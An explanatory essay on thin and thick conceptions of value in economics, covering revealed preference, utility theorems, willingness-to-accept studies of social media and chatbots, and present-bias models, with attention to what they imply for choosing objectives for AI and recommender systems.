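# Thin and thick conceptions of value in economics, and their use in setting objectives for AI systems

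## What thin and thick mean when applied to value

Economists usually describe what a person values by ranking the options open to her. The ranking might show that she prefers tea to coffee, but not why, or whether she is glad that she does. A thin conception of value includes only the ranking, or numbers that represent it. A thick conception also includes her reasons, the social meaning of what she does, or whether she endorses her choice on reflection. Economists and philosophers have debated the difference for decades, mostly in relation to welfare and the scope of economics. The difference now matters to software engineers too, because they often need a number for a system to increase, and people's choices are an easy place to get one.

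*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a party. A guest standing beside a bowl of potato chips has eaten nearly all of them before she knows it, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. She may love chips and want more, or she may be hoping, even as he refills it, that he will move the bowl away so she stops eating. He can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. A blanket rule against refilling would also be wrong, because he could have refilled a bowl of salad without this worry. A list of foods not to refill wouldn't work either, since some people have this trouble with nuts and others don't.

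The party example shows the differences between several terms that people tend to use interchangeably. A *preference* is one person's ranking of options, without her reasons for it. A *revealed preference* is a ranking that an observer infers from what she chose when other options were available. A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers: if she prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y). Suppose that on arriving the guest ranks a few chips above none, and none above the whole bowl. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. The numbers are more constrained if the ranking also covers gambles and obeys certain axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as the famous case. Despite the name, utility in this sense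 does not measure pleasure or benefit.

*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Some theories identify it with satisfied preferences and others do not. An *objective* is the quantity that builders train or tune a system to increase. People can have objectives too, as when a host judges his party by the number of chips eaten.

With each chip, the guest acts as though she prefers eating another to stopping. An observer who builds the guest's utility function from that behaviour will give the empty bowl the highest number, though the guest ranked it last when she arrived. This leaves open which ranking, if either, tracks her welfare, and what the host ought to take as his objective. Kleinberg and colleagues settle the first question by stipulation. They divide the guest into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, treat the forward-looking self's preferences as her actual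 preferences, and build a formal model of people browsing a media platform on that assumption. They grant that one might equally say she has two inconsistent sets of preferences. Siding with the forward-looking self seems reasonable, but the guest's behaviour doesn't require it.

### Where the words come from

The terms "thick" and "thin" have three sources, which do not quite agree. The oldest is an example from Gilbert Ryle, which *Thick Description* (1973), by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, did much to make famous. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because he has a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. A camera would record the same movement each time, and the thin description of all three boys is "rapidly contracting his right eyelids". A thick description specifies which boy is twitching, which is signalling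 and which is making fun of the signaller. The emptied bowl can also be described thinly or thickly.

According to *A confusion of tongues* (Descombes, 2002), Ryle's thick description is a thin one with adverbial information added, while Geertz's anthropologist has no access to thin descriptions, only to conflicting interpretations. This difference matters for data about choices. On Ryle's view, one could log what the guest ate and add the adverbial information later, whereas on Geertz's, somebody has already interpreted her behaviour by the time there is a log, for instance by deciding that absent-minded eating counts as choosing.

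Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" to ethics in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He seems to have taken the adjective from Ryle and Geertz, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. R. M. Hare had made much the same distinction in 1952, using different terms. Calling an act cruel both judges and describes it, since many bad acts are not cruel, whereas calling it bad says little beyond the judgment. Williams's examples of thick concepts are coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. He calls such concepts "world-guided" because facts control whether the word applies, and "action-guiding" because, where it does apply, somebody often has a reason to act.

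Williams doubts that a word like "cruel" can always be split into a neutral description and a mark of disapproval. He argues that to predict how a community will apply such a word to a new case, an outsider has to grasp, at least in imagination, what its members care about when they use it. If he is right, a list of observable features, however long, may not pick out the same acts as "cruel", which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure a thick value by its outward signs.

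The third source is the closest to economics. In "Rationality", the opening chapter of *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster sets out what he calls, after a similar usage in John Rawls, the thin theory of rationality. It requires consistency among a person's beliefs, among her desires, and between both of these and her actions. It does not otherwise examine the desires. A guest who wants to finish the chips and eats them all is rational in this sense, as is one who wants none and eats none. Elster contrasts the thin theory with a broad theory that goes beyond these formal requirements. Mongin (1991), in an essay on Elster, roughly equates the thin theory with the economist's apparatus of preferences and opportunity sets (the options within a person's reach), and considers the broad theory close to a theory of the true and the right.

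An economist's ranking is thin in Elster's and Ryle's senses, but it doesn't fit Williams's usage well, because his thin concepts, such as good and right, express an evaluation and a report like "She took the chips and left the salad" does not. Writers who ask for thicker models of value therefore often want both more description of the choice and some evaluation of it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for designing AI systems and institutions around what people value, explicitly takes its sense of "thick" from both ethics and anthropology.

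Political science uses "thick" in its own way, which can mislead readers who know the other usages. Johnson (1996) discusses Green and Shapiro, two critics of rational choice theory who call an account "thick-rational" if it specifies the actors' interests and goals. A model in which every legislator wants to be re-elected would qualify, even though it leaves out why she wants this and whether she endorses wanting it. People who complain that economics has a thin view of value are objecting to the absence of that information.

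### Two ways of thickening

People who find the ranking too thin have two different repairs in mind, and they often run them together.

One repair, called *sorting* here, keeps preferences but counts only some of them. It separates an *impulsive preference*, which governs choice in the moment and which the person may reject before or after, from a *reflective preference*, which she holds, or would hold, with time and information to consider the matter. Kleinberg and colleagues do this when they side with the guest's forward-looking self. Edelman and colleagues list other versions: behavioural economists distinguish "normative" from "behavioral" preferences, welfare economists exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and some philosophers propose "laundered" preferences, corrected for bias. Each version produces another ranking, so one can still write down a utility function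 and maximise it.

The other repair, *adding content*, brings in what no ranking contains, such as reasons, social meaning, and commitments in Amartya Sen's sense of acting on a principle even when doing so lowers one's own welfare. Perhaps the guest finished the chips because the host had fried them himself and she thought it rude to leave any. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts her career above her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They want models that can represent a person valuing honesty because it enables trust, or guarding her health to be present for her children.

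Suppose two guests at the party both decide, on reflection, that they would rather stop at five chips, Ana because she is watching her salt and Ben because he wants to leave some for people who have not had any. Sorting removes the impulse to go on eating and correctly returns the same ranking for both. Then the host brings out a second bowl. Ben's reason no longer applies, so he would happily have more, but Ana's still does. A host who has only the ranking must ask them again, whereas a host who knows their reasons can work out that only Ben would want more. Edelman and colleagues claim that thick models in general have this advantage, because values that come with their justifications can guide decisions in situations where nobody has yet stated a preference.

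A defender of utility functions has a good reply: describe the options more finely. "Ten chips while others go without" and "ten chips when there are plenty" are different options, Ben ranks them differently, and a utility function over such options represents him perfectly well. Edelman and colleagues come close to conceding this, since they object that rankings cannot encode justifications without impractically large state spaces (enormous lists of separately described situations). So part of the dispute is practical, because someone has to learn Ben's ranking situation by situation when one sentence from him would have covered most of them.

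Rankings also leave out the reasons behind them. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round. The rankings show that the groups disagree, but not that one appeals to truth-seeking and democratic deliberation while the other appeals to dignity and safety. The two sides could argue about those reasons and perhaps reconcile them. Describing the options more finely would show the disagreement in more detail but would still omit the reasons for it.

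Edelman and colleagues also make a more ambitious objection, that sorting tacitly depends on content from outside the ranking. A ranking does not specify what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice, so whoever builds the filter must decide using some view of what is good for people. This seems right. In the chips example, the decision to side with the forward-looking self did not come from the guest's choices. But this does not show that the finished system must represent reasons, because a designer could make the value judgement once, build the filter, and hand over a sorted ranking with no reasons in it. The case of the second bowl supports that conclusion better, because there the reasons serve a purpose that no filter could.

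Adding content to a conception of value still leaves the work of sorting the reasons people stand by from those they don't. A guest can clearly explain that they are emptying the bowl because it's a party, then disown that reason the next morning.

### What a thin conception is good for

Economists left the reasons out deliberately, because a thin conception lets them study choices without approving or disapproving of what people want. McCubbins argues that critics who call people irrational are usually judging their goals, whereas the assumption that people are rational requires no view of whether those goals are reasonable, since different people find pleasure in different things.

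The thin conception also requires very little information. Edelman and colleagues count school choice mechanisms and kidney exchanges among the institutions that rest on preferences. A procedure that matches children to schools can run on each family's ordering of the schools. If officials also asked for reasons, they would have to decide how to use them, and some would start grading them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the approach at length, but they call its central assumption "wildly successful" and credit it with forming the foundation of modern economics and influencing law, sociology and cognitive science. They attribute much of its appeal to the promise that an observer can derive a person's preferences directly from her choices. This is sometimes possible. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, longer sessions on a platform would mean happier users if impulse played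 no part in people's decisions.

Thick descriptions can have the wrong content, a risk that rankings avoid. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, agrees with Williams that thin concepts are relatively empty, but replies that "content is a virtue only if it is the right content". Concepts that presuppose racist views are as thick as any other. A designer who replaces a bare ranking with a rich account of what people value has to defend that account, and the people it describes may not share it.

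These advantages look different once something optimises the measure. An analyst who describes the party with a thin measure may get the guest wrong without causing further harm, but a system that optimises the measure acts on the mistake. Suppose the objective is the number of chips eaten. With ordinary chips, that number may well rise and fall with how much people enjoy themselves. But suppose the host then engineers his chips precisely to maximise consumption, an image that Kleinberg and colleagues offer while admitting that it stretches the metaphor. He tries many recipes and keeps any that raises the count, even if it adds only a single chip and spoils everyone's evening, because the count does not measure enjoyment. The system has no reason to protect what the measure leaves out, though it may survive anyway. In their analysis, some changes that raise *engagement* (measured use of a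 service, such as clicks or session length) make users happier and others make them less happy, and a platform that watches only engagement will struggle to tell which kind it has made. Even the platform they model, which cares only about its users' well-being, can go wrong in this way.

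## Reading preferences from choices

Economists once thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction in a person's head, which nobody could measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed doing without it. He started from what a shopper buys at given prices and asked what conditions her purchases must meet if they all follow from a single ranking of the options. Anyone who knows the prices and her purchases can then check whether such a ranking exists. By 1948 he was calling the approach revealed preference.

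Economists call his condition the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper picks x when she could have had y, she must not pick y on another occasion when she could have had x.

Suppose she buys only bread and cheese. On Monday a loaf costs $1 and a cheese costs $2, and she spends $5 on one loaf and two cheeses. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends $5 on two loaves and one cheese, again buying more of the more expensive food. Each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $4 but turned it down, which breaks the axiom.

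No utility function fits these purchases if she would always rather have more food than less. Here u(1, 2) is the number the function gives to one loaf and two cheeses. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket plus another loaf with her $5, but she didn't, so u(1, 2) ≥ u(3, 1) > u(2, 1). On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket plus another cheese, so u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 3) > u(1, 2). These results contradict each other. Without the assumption that she prefers more food, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit these purchases, and any others.

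### What the theorems prove

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can satisfy it and still choose in a circle, taking x over y, y over z and z over x. A stronger condition, the generalized axiom, rules out circles of any length in which at least one chosen basket cost more than the basket she passed over. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases and prices satisfies this condition if and only if some utility function rises with the amount of each good and gives every purchase the highest number among the baskets she could afford.

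Afriat's proof also provides a way to build the function. Take a second shopper who does use the spare dollar, buying three loaves and one cheese on Monday and one loaf and three cheeses on Tuesday. Neither basket was affordable on the other day, so her purchases pass. One function that fits them is

u(b, c) = the smaller of b + 2c and 2b + c,

where b is loaves and c is cheeses. The two expressions are what the basket costs at Monday's and Tuesday's prices. Monday's purchase scores 5, and nothing else she could afford on Monday scores more, since b + 2c could not exceed her $5. The same goes for Tuesday.

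However, other functions fit equally well. If we add 1 to the first expression, the function still fits both purchases but now ranks Monday's basket above Tuesday's, and adding 1 to the second expression instead gives the opposite ranking. So her receipts are consistent with a ranking, but they don't show which of the two baskets she prefers. The test can also be too easy to pass. If prices never change and her income rises every week, she will pass whatever she buys, as long as she spends all her money.

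The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, from 1944, covers gambles. It assumes that a person can rank any two gambles, that her rankings contain no cycles, that small enough changes in the odds don't reverse a strict preference (continuity), and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion doesn't change which she prefers (independence). If these assumptions hold, each outcome can be assigned a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average.

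Suppose someone ranks a week in Rome above a week in Oslo, and Oslo above staying at home. We can set Rome at 1 and home at 0. If she is indifferent between Oslo for certain and a 70% chance of Rome (with home otherwise), then Oslo gets 0.7. We can use these scores to predict her choices between gambles she has not yet faced. She should prefer an even chance of Oslo or home, which scores 0.35, to a 30% chance of Rome (with home otherwise), which scores 0.30. As with a temperature scale, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful.

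The theorem does not justify reading the 0.7 as 70% of the enjoyment of Rome. She might expect to enjoy Oslo very little and give it 0.7 because she hates uncertainty. The theorem also does not show whether she wants the trip for herself or is visiting a sick aunt out of duty. Afriat's theorem has the same limits, since the shopper might be buying for a neighbour.

Inferring welfare from a ranking requires further premises, none of which follows from either theorem. The economist Douglas Bernheim lists the ones standard welfare economics uses: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern her judgments, and she follows those preferences in seeking to benefit herself. Given these premises, an economist can find out whether Norma is better off with a salad than a sandwich by asking which she would choose.

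### Choices with noise in them

People do not always choose the same thing from the same options, and a strict test would call most of them inconsistent. The usual remedy is the *logit model*, which gives each option c a probability of being the one chosen:

P(c) = exp(β·U(c)) / Σ exp(β·U(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ on offer and β measures how reliably the person picks what she ranks higher. With β at zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes close to always choosing the best option. Between two options, only the difference in utility matters. If β times the difference is 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time. AI developers fit the same formula to human judgements when they train reward models.

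A well-known flaw of the model is that adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the others. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. The formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, though surely she would still drive about half the time.

A deeper problem is that the fitted curve does not determine the person's utilities, because only the product β·U appears in the formula. A person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can look the same as one with mild preferences who chooses carefully. Reversing the signs of both β and U also changes nothing, so the same data fit somebody who reliably picks what she likes least. Our reasons for rejecting that explanation of a commuter's choices come from outside the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues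 cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a general preference for simpler explanations does not rule out such readings.

### Putting money on it

Economists cannot add up rankings across people, so they often convert them to money. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give to get something, and *willingness to accept* is the least she would take to give it up. *Consumer surplus* is her willingness to pay minus the price. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) gives the example of a buyer who would pay $100 for shoes that cost $70 and so gains $30. *How much is social media worth?* explains that the surplus across all buyers is the area under the demand curve and above the price.

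Willingness to pay is usually lower than willingness to accept, and for free online services the gap can be very large. Brynjolfsson and co-authors suggest that people are not used to paying for such services and may give low answers in protest. The studies of free services therefore mostly ask about willingness to accept.

Asking people for a figure gives them a reason to haggle. A Facebook user who would give up the service for $30 might demand $80 if she thinks her answer sets the payment. Under the *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure*, published in 1964, her answer doesn't set the payment. She names the lowest amount she would accept, then a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least what she named, she gives up the service and receives the offer, which may be more than she named. If it is lower, she keeps the service and gets nothing.

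Under these rules, naming $30 is her best reply. If she names $50 instead, the outcome changes only when the offer falls between $30 and $50, and then she keeps a service worth $30 to her when she could have sold it for more. If she names $10, the outcome changes only when the offer falls between $10 and $30, and then she sells the service for less than it is worth to her. In every other case, the result is the same as if she had named $30. So she never gains by naming a false price, whatever the odds of each offer.

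A small error carries only a small penalty, though. If offers are spread evenly from $0 to $200, overstating her value by $20 costs her $1 on average. The procedure removes the reason to lie but gives her little reason to work out her value to within a few dollars.

Brynjolfsson and co-authors mainly used a simpler method, asking each person a single question about whether she would keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a stated sum. The sum varied by person, from $1 to $1,000. They carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, paying only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. Among a representative sample of American users, the median willingness to accept was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The confidence intervals were wide enough that the fall may be due to chance. A separate test with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure gave values for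 Facebook that did not differ significantly.

In a European laboratory, students needed a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps, €6.79 for Instagram and nothing for Twitter. The team also ran a much larger American survey about whole categories of service, with no real money at stake. In 2017, the median amounts wanted for giving up a category for a year were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $322 for social media and $155 for instant messaging. These results are hard to reconcile, because the median European student wanted more for one month without a single messaging app than the median American wanted for a year without any. Some of the gap is due to different populations and the lack of real payments in the survey, but it is a reason not to rely on any single figure. For the survey, the team put more weight on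 changes from year to year than on levels.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, offered 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to leave for a month. Of those offered $5, 81% refused, and of those offered $100, 24% did. The researchers fitted a logit curve to the refusals and found the offer at which the chance of refusal was one half. In the model, that amount of money and a month of Facebook are equally good. The median was $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. Using people's rankings of other services relative to Facebook, they estimated that ten digital goods generate $2.52 trillion of welfare a year in these countries, about 6% of combined GDP. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

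Such totals depend heavily on whether one multiplies the number of users by the mean or the median valuation. The Facebook valuations in the 13-country study are medians. For AI chatbots in the United States, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean willingness to accept of $124.50 a month in March 2026 and a median of $11.40. It puts the total surplus at $172 billion a year, which matches the mean times twelve months times 115 million users. With the median, the total would be about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for a sum, but it lets a minority with very high valuations account for most of the total.

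Some chatbot users pay for a subscription, and the method accounts for this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that a person who gives up a product also stops paying for it. If a chatbot is worth $50 a month to her and costs $20, she should need to be paid only $30 to give it up, which is her consumer surplus.

### What if everyone else left too?

In follow-up interviews, the European students said they valued WhatsApp highly because they needed it to coordinate with family, friends and classmates. But if a person pays to stay on a platform because everyone else is there, her payment doesn't show that she is glad the platform exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the difference between how much people value staying on a platform that others use and how much they value its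 existence.

They write u(1, X) for a person's utility when she uses a platform and a share X of other people do too, and u(0, X) when she stays off it. The standard measure is u(1, X) − u(0, X), her gain from using the platform when other people's use stays the same. Her gain from the platform existing at all is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), where u(0, 0) is her utility when nobody uses it. Earlier studies in effect assumed that non-users are equally well off however many others join. But if she feels left out when she stays off the platform, u(0, X) falls as X grows, and the standard measure overstates her gain from the platform existing. She can then be in what they call a *product market trap*, where she prefers to use the product given that others do, but would prefer that nobody had it.

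The researchers recruited American college students in the summer of 2023, and their main samples had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, presented as a series of yes-or-no offers that narrowed each student's value to a range of $20. Each student first said how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. She then answered again, supposing that all participating students at her university were being paid to deactivate their accounts. Finally, she chose between keeping everyone's accounts active and deactivating them all, including her own. The researchers measured how much she would pay to have them all deactivated by offering her money to keep them active and seeing how much she would turn down.

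| Average for active users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others have the same offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount she would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

On average, a TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to quit the platform alone, but would pay $24 to have everyone quit. The difference implies that being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse for her than being on a campus where no one has it. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to quit. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who use a platform they wish did not exist most often cite fear of missing out, though some also mention entertainment, information or addiction. Map apps, which people use mostly alone, had a positive average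 value even when everyone was to lose them.

The result for TikTok is stronger than the one for Instagram, where the median user would have needed $10 to agree to a shutdown. Both results come from students willing to take part in a deactivation study, who made up 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users the researchers asked. The campus-wide shutdown never took place, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up. Participants in the Instagram and maps experiments gave the shutdown about a 45% chance on average. Answers to a hypothetical question showed a different pattern, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users saying they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. The exact amounts therefore deserve some caution, but the central finding does not depend much on them, since many students who demanded money to leave on their own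 would also pay for everyone to leave.

These answers are consistent with the weak axiom, because leaving TikTok by herself and leaving together with other students are different options, which a student can rank differently. But an observer would be wrong to conclude from her daily use of TikTok that she benefits from its existence. The researchers exposed this mistake without a thicker conception of value, by offering people a choice that the market never does.

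### The case for mindless economics

Results like this one help those who want economists to stick to choices. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known statement of that position. Gul and Pesendorfer were replying to economists who hoped that psychology and brain scans would correct the standard models. In their view, those models describe choices, not mental processes, so a finding about the brain cannot refute them. A review in Econlib (2006) compares using such findings against the models to using a study of cats to disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but it also complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to winning the argument by definition.

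Choices alone can produce predictions, so the position is more than a definition. The shopper bought three loaves and one cheese on Monday, and one loaf and three cheeses on Tuesday. On Wednesday loaves and cheeses cost $1 each and she has $4 to spend. If her ranking hasn't changed and she spends it all, she will buy between one and three loaves. A basket with more than three loaves, and the rest spent on cheese, would have cost less than $5 on Monday, when she chose three loaves and one cheese instead. She can still afford three loaves and one cheese on Wednesday, so buying more loaves would contradict Monday's choice. Tuesday's purchase rules out less than one loaf in the same way. An economist can make this prediction without knowing whether she likes cheese or is feeding a family, and her purchase on Wednesday could show that it was wrong.

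The thin conception also protects people from experts who think they know better. Bernheim argues that we should defer to a person's judgment about her own life because it is her life and because only she has direct access to how it feels. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that standard economics should not try, like a therapist, to improve what people want. They can therefore equate welfare with choice without claiming that people never choose badly.

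This is a good defence of an economist who wants to explain a market. It is a much weaker defence of someone who wants to use the same numbers to decide what people should get, because that person needs choices to be evidence of what is good for people, and a definition supplies no evidence. *How mindless is standard economics really?* also raises an objection from within economics, arguing that standard theory already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because the theory has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

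### Choices also depend on beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long objected that choices do not reveal preferences by themselves, because people's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. In an example of Bernheim's, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside earlier, but she now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box. An observer who knows what is in the boxes but doesn't know about her mistake will wrongly conclude that she prefers pears to apples.

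The observer could redescribe her choice as one between a box she thinks holds bananas and a box she thinks holds apples. That gets her preference right, but he has to know her beliefs first, so he is no longer inferring it from her behaviour alone.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that beliefs show up in choices too. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices among many different bets obey certain axioms, one can work out a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. But his method assumes that each outcome is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs. Suppose she prefers a bet that gives her an umbrella if it rains to one that gives her an umbrella if it stays dry. She may think rain is likely, or she may have more use for an umbrella in the rain, which Savage's method rules out by assumption.

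In the TikTok study, too, the $55 that students demanded to leave the platform by themselves depends on their beliefs about what they would miss. Bursztyn and co-authors acknowledge that students might really be excluded or might be misjudging this. Students would demand the same amount either way, so we cannot infer from it how bad leaving would actually be.

### Choices also depend on the menu

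Amartya Sen describes a guest who likes cake but does not want to take the largest slice. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. She has chosen small over medium and then medium over small, with both available each time, which breaks the weak axiom. But she is not confused. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, retells a similar story of Sen's, about somebody who will not take the last apple but happily takes one when there are more, and concludes that a reversal of choice need not be a change of preference unless preference is defined as choice.

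As with Ben and the chips, describing the options in more detail removes the contradiction, because "the medium slice when it is the largest" and "the medium slice when there is a larger one" are different options. Sen distinguishes the bare outcome from the *comprehensive outcome*, which includes how it came about.

It is hard to decide which differences between two occasions should make the options different. If any difference does, no option ever comes up twice, and no choice can contradict another. Even the shopper who kept buying the more expensive food would count as consistent, because "two loaves and one cheese on Monday" is not the same option as "two loaves and one cheese on Tuesday". A utility function would fit her choices and anyone else's, whatever they were.

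The theory rules out fewer patterns of choice when options are described in more detail. With three sizes of slice, a host can offer four different plates (three pairs and one with all three sizes), and a guest can choose one slice from each in 24 ways (2 × 2 × 2 × 3). If she has a fixed ranking of the sizes with no ties, only 6 of the 24 patterns can occur. If the description also records whether a slice is the largest on the plate, 10 can occur, including the polite guest's. If every slice on every plate counts as a separate option, the theory excludes none of the 24.

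The middle description is the useful one because it fits the polite guest and still rules out 14 patterns. But the ranking doesn't show which description to use. An observer with enough data could find the right one by trying different descriptions and keeping whichever predicts best, though he might try the icing, the position on the plate and the time of day before he tried size. If he knew that the guest doesn't want to look greedy, he could start with size.

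## Impulse and self-control in models of utility

The polite guest takes a different slice because the plate has changed, but people also change their choices when only the time of choosing changes. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone choosing in February between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They expect that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off. Economists call it a *choice reversal* when someone picks x over y in one setting and y over x in another, with the same options. Such a person seems to have two rankings. Economists have several ways to describe this person without giving up utility functions, one of which involves no inner conflict.

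### Present bias

Economists usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. If a person weights tomorrow's utility by δ, she weights the next day's by δ² and the day after that by δ³. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether someone who makes the best plan she can today will still want to follow it later, if everything turns out as she expected. He proved that only constant discounting guarantees that she will. With a constant rate, Wednesday counts δ times as much as Tuesday whether she is deciding on Monday or on Tuesday. With any other pattern, the relative weight of the two days can change as they get closer, and she may drop the plan.

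The most common alternative adds one number, β. Phelps and Pollak used it in 1968 to describe how one generation treats the next, and Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to the way one person treats her own future:

U(t) = u(t) + β[δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + δ³·u(t+3) + …].

Here u(t) is her utility in period t alone, and U(t) is what she tries to maximise when she chooses in period t. If β is 1, she discounts at a constant rate. If β is less than 1, she discounts all future utility by the same extra factor, whether it comes tomorrow or next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this *present bias*.

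Suppose that scrolling through her phone on Tuesday night gives a woman 6 units of utility at once and takes away 10 on Wednesday, when she is tired and behind with her work. Going to bed gives her 0. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. On Tuesday night, scrolling is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, so she scrolls. On Monday she had the same information, but both the pleasure and the loss were still in the future, so scrolling was worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and she would have ruled it out if she could.

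A merely impatient person can also scroll on Tuesday. If β is 1 and δ is 0.5, scrolling is again worth 6 − 5 = 1. But on Monday it was worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5, so she already wanted to scroll the next day. A record of Tuesday's scrolling doesn't distinguish the two women, although only the first would have liked somebody to take her phone away.

The 6 and the 10 are amounts of utility, not money. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) warn against applying present bias directly to payments, because a present-biased person may choose to be paid later so that she can't spend the money right away.

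### Naive and sophisticated people

A present-biased person's choices also depend on what she expects to choose later. On Monday, a *naive* person believes that she will go to bed early on Tuesday, while a *sophisticated* person knows that she won't. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the two using a cinema that shows a mediocre film this Saturday and a better one on each of the next three Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β and δ are again 0.5 and 1.

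First, suppose she must miss one film to write a report, which brings the same later reward whenever she writes it. Without present bias she would write it at once and miss the film worth 3. The naive person compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and waits. She reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated person also waits at first. But on the second Saturday she can see that she would put the report off again on the third, so she would end up losing 13 on the fourth. That feels like 6.5, which is more than the 5 she would lose now, so she writes the report.

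Self-knowledge can also do harm. Suppose instead that she has a ticket for just one of the four films. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 now beats half of 13. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this. On the second Saturday she would therefore expect waiting to get her only the 8, which feels like 4, so she would take the 5. She foresees that too, so on the first Saturday she expects waiting to get her only the 5, which feels like 2.5, and she takes the 3, the worst film of the four.

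The two people have identical preferences but choose differently because they have different beliefs about their future selves. An observer who knows only their choices faces the same problem as the observer watching Norma pick a box of fruit.

Strotz describes two strategies for a person who foresees the problem. She can plan around her later disobedience, as the sophisticated filmgoer does, or she can use a *commitment device*, an arrangement that restricts her own later choices. (Sen uses "commitment" differently, for a matter of principle.) Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so. On Monday, the sophisticated scroller would accept any immediate loss below 2 to have her phone blocked on Tuesday night. The block also has to be hard to undo, because on Tuesday she would accept a loss of up to 1 to lift it. The naive person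 would give up nothing for the block, since she thinks she doesn't need it.

### Temptation as a cost

In the β-δ model, a person who goes to bed early instead of using her phone misses the pleasure of using it, but resisting it takes no effort. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, tried to account for that effort. Four years before their case for mindless economics, they were already relying only on choices, in this case between menus. Their example is a person who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but expects to crave the hamburger by lunchtime. She may pick a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger off the menu, or she may go somewhere that serves both and resist.

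They prove that if her ranking of menus satisfies certain axioms, two functions represent it. One, u, ranks the options when she can have only one of them and so faces no temptation. The other, v, measures how tempting each option is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)],

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. She takes the option with the highest u + v. If something else on the menu was more tempting, the difference in v is what it costs her to resist.

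In the scrolling example, let going to bed have u = 0 and v = 0, and let scrolling have u = −4 (its 6 minus its 10) and v = 3. With the phone in the room she still goes to bed, because u + v is 0 for bed and −4 + 3 = −1 for scrolling. But resisting lowers the evening's value by 3, so it is worth −3 instead of the 0 it would be worth with the phone at the office. If v is 5 for scrolling, she scrolls, and the evening is worth (−4 + 5) − 5 = −4. She would pay to leave the phone at the office in both cases, even though she wouldn't use it in the first and her preferences do not change between morning and night.

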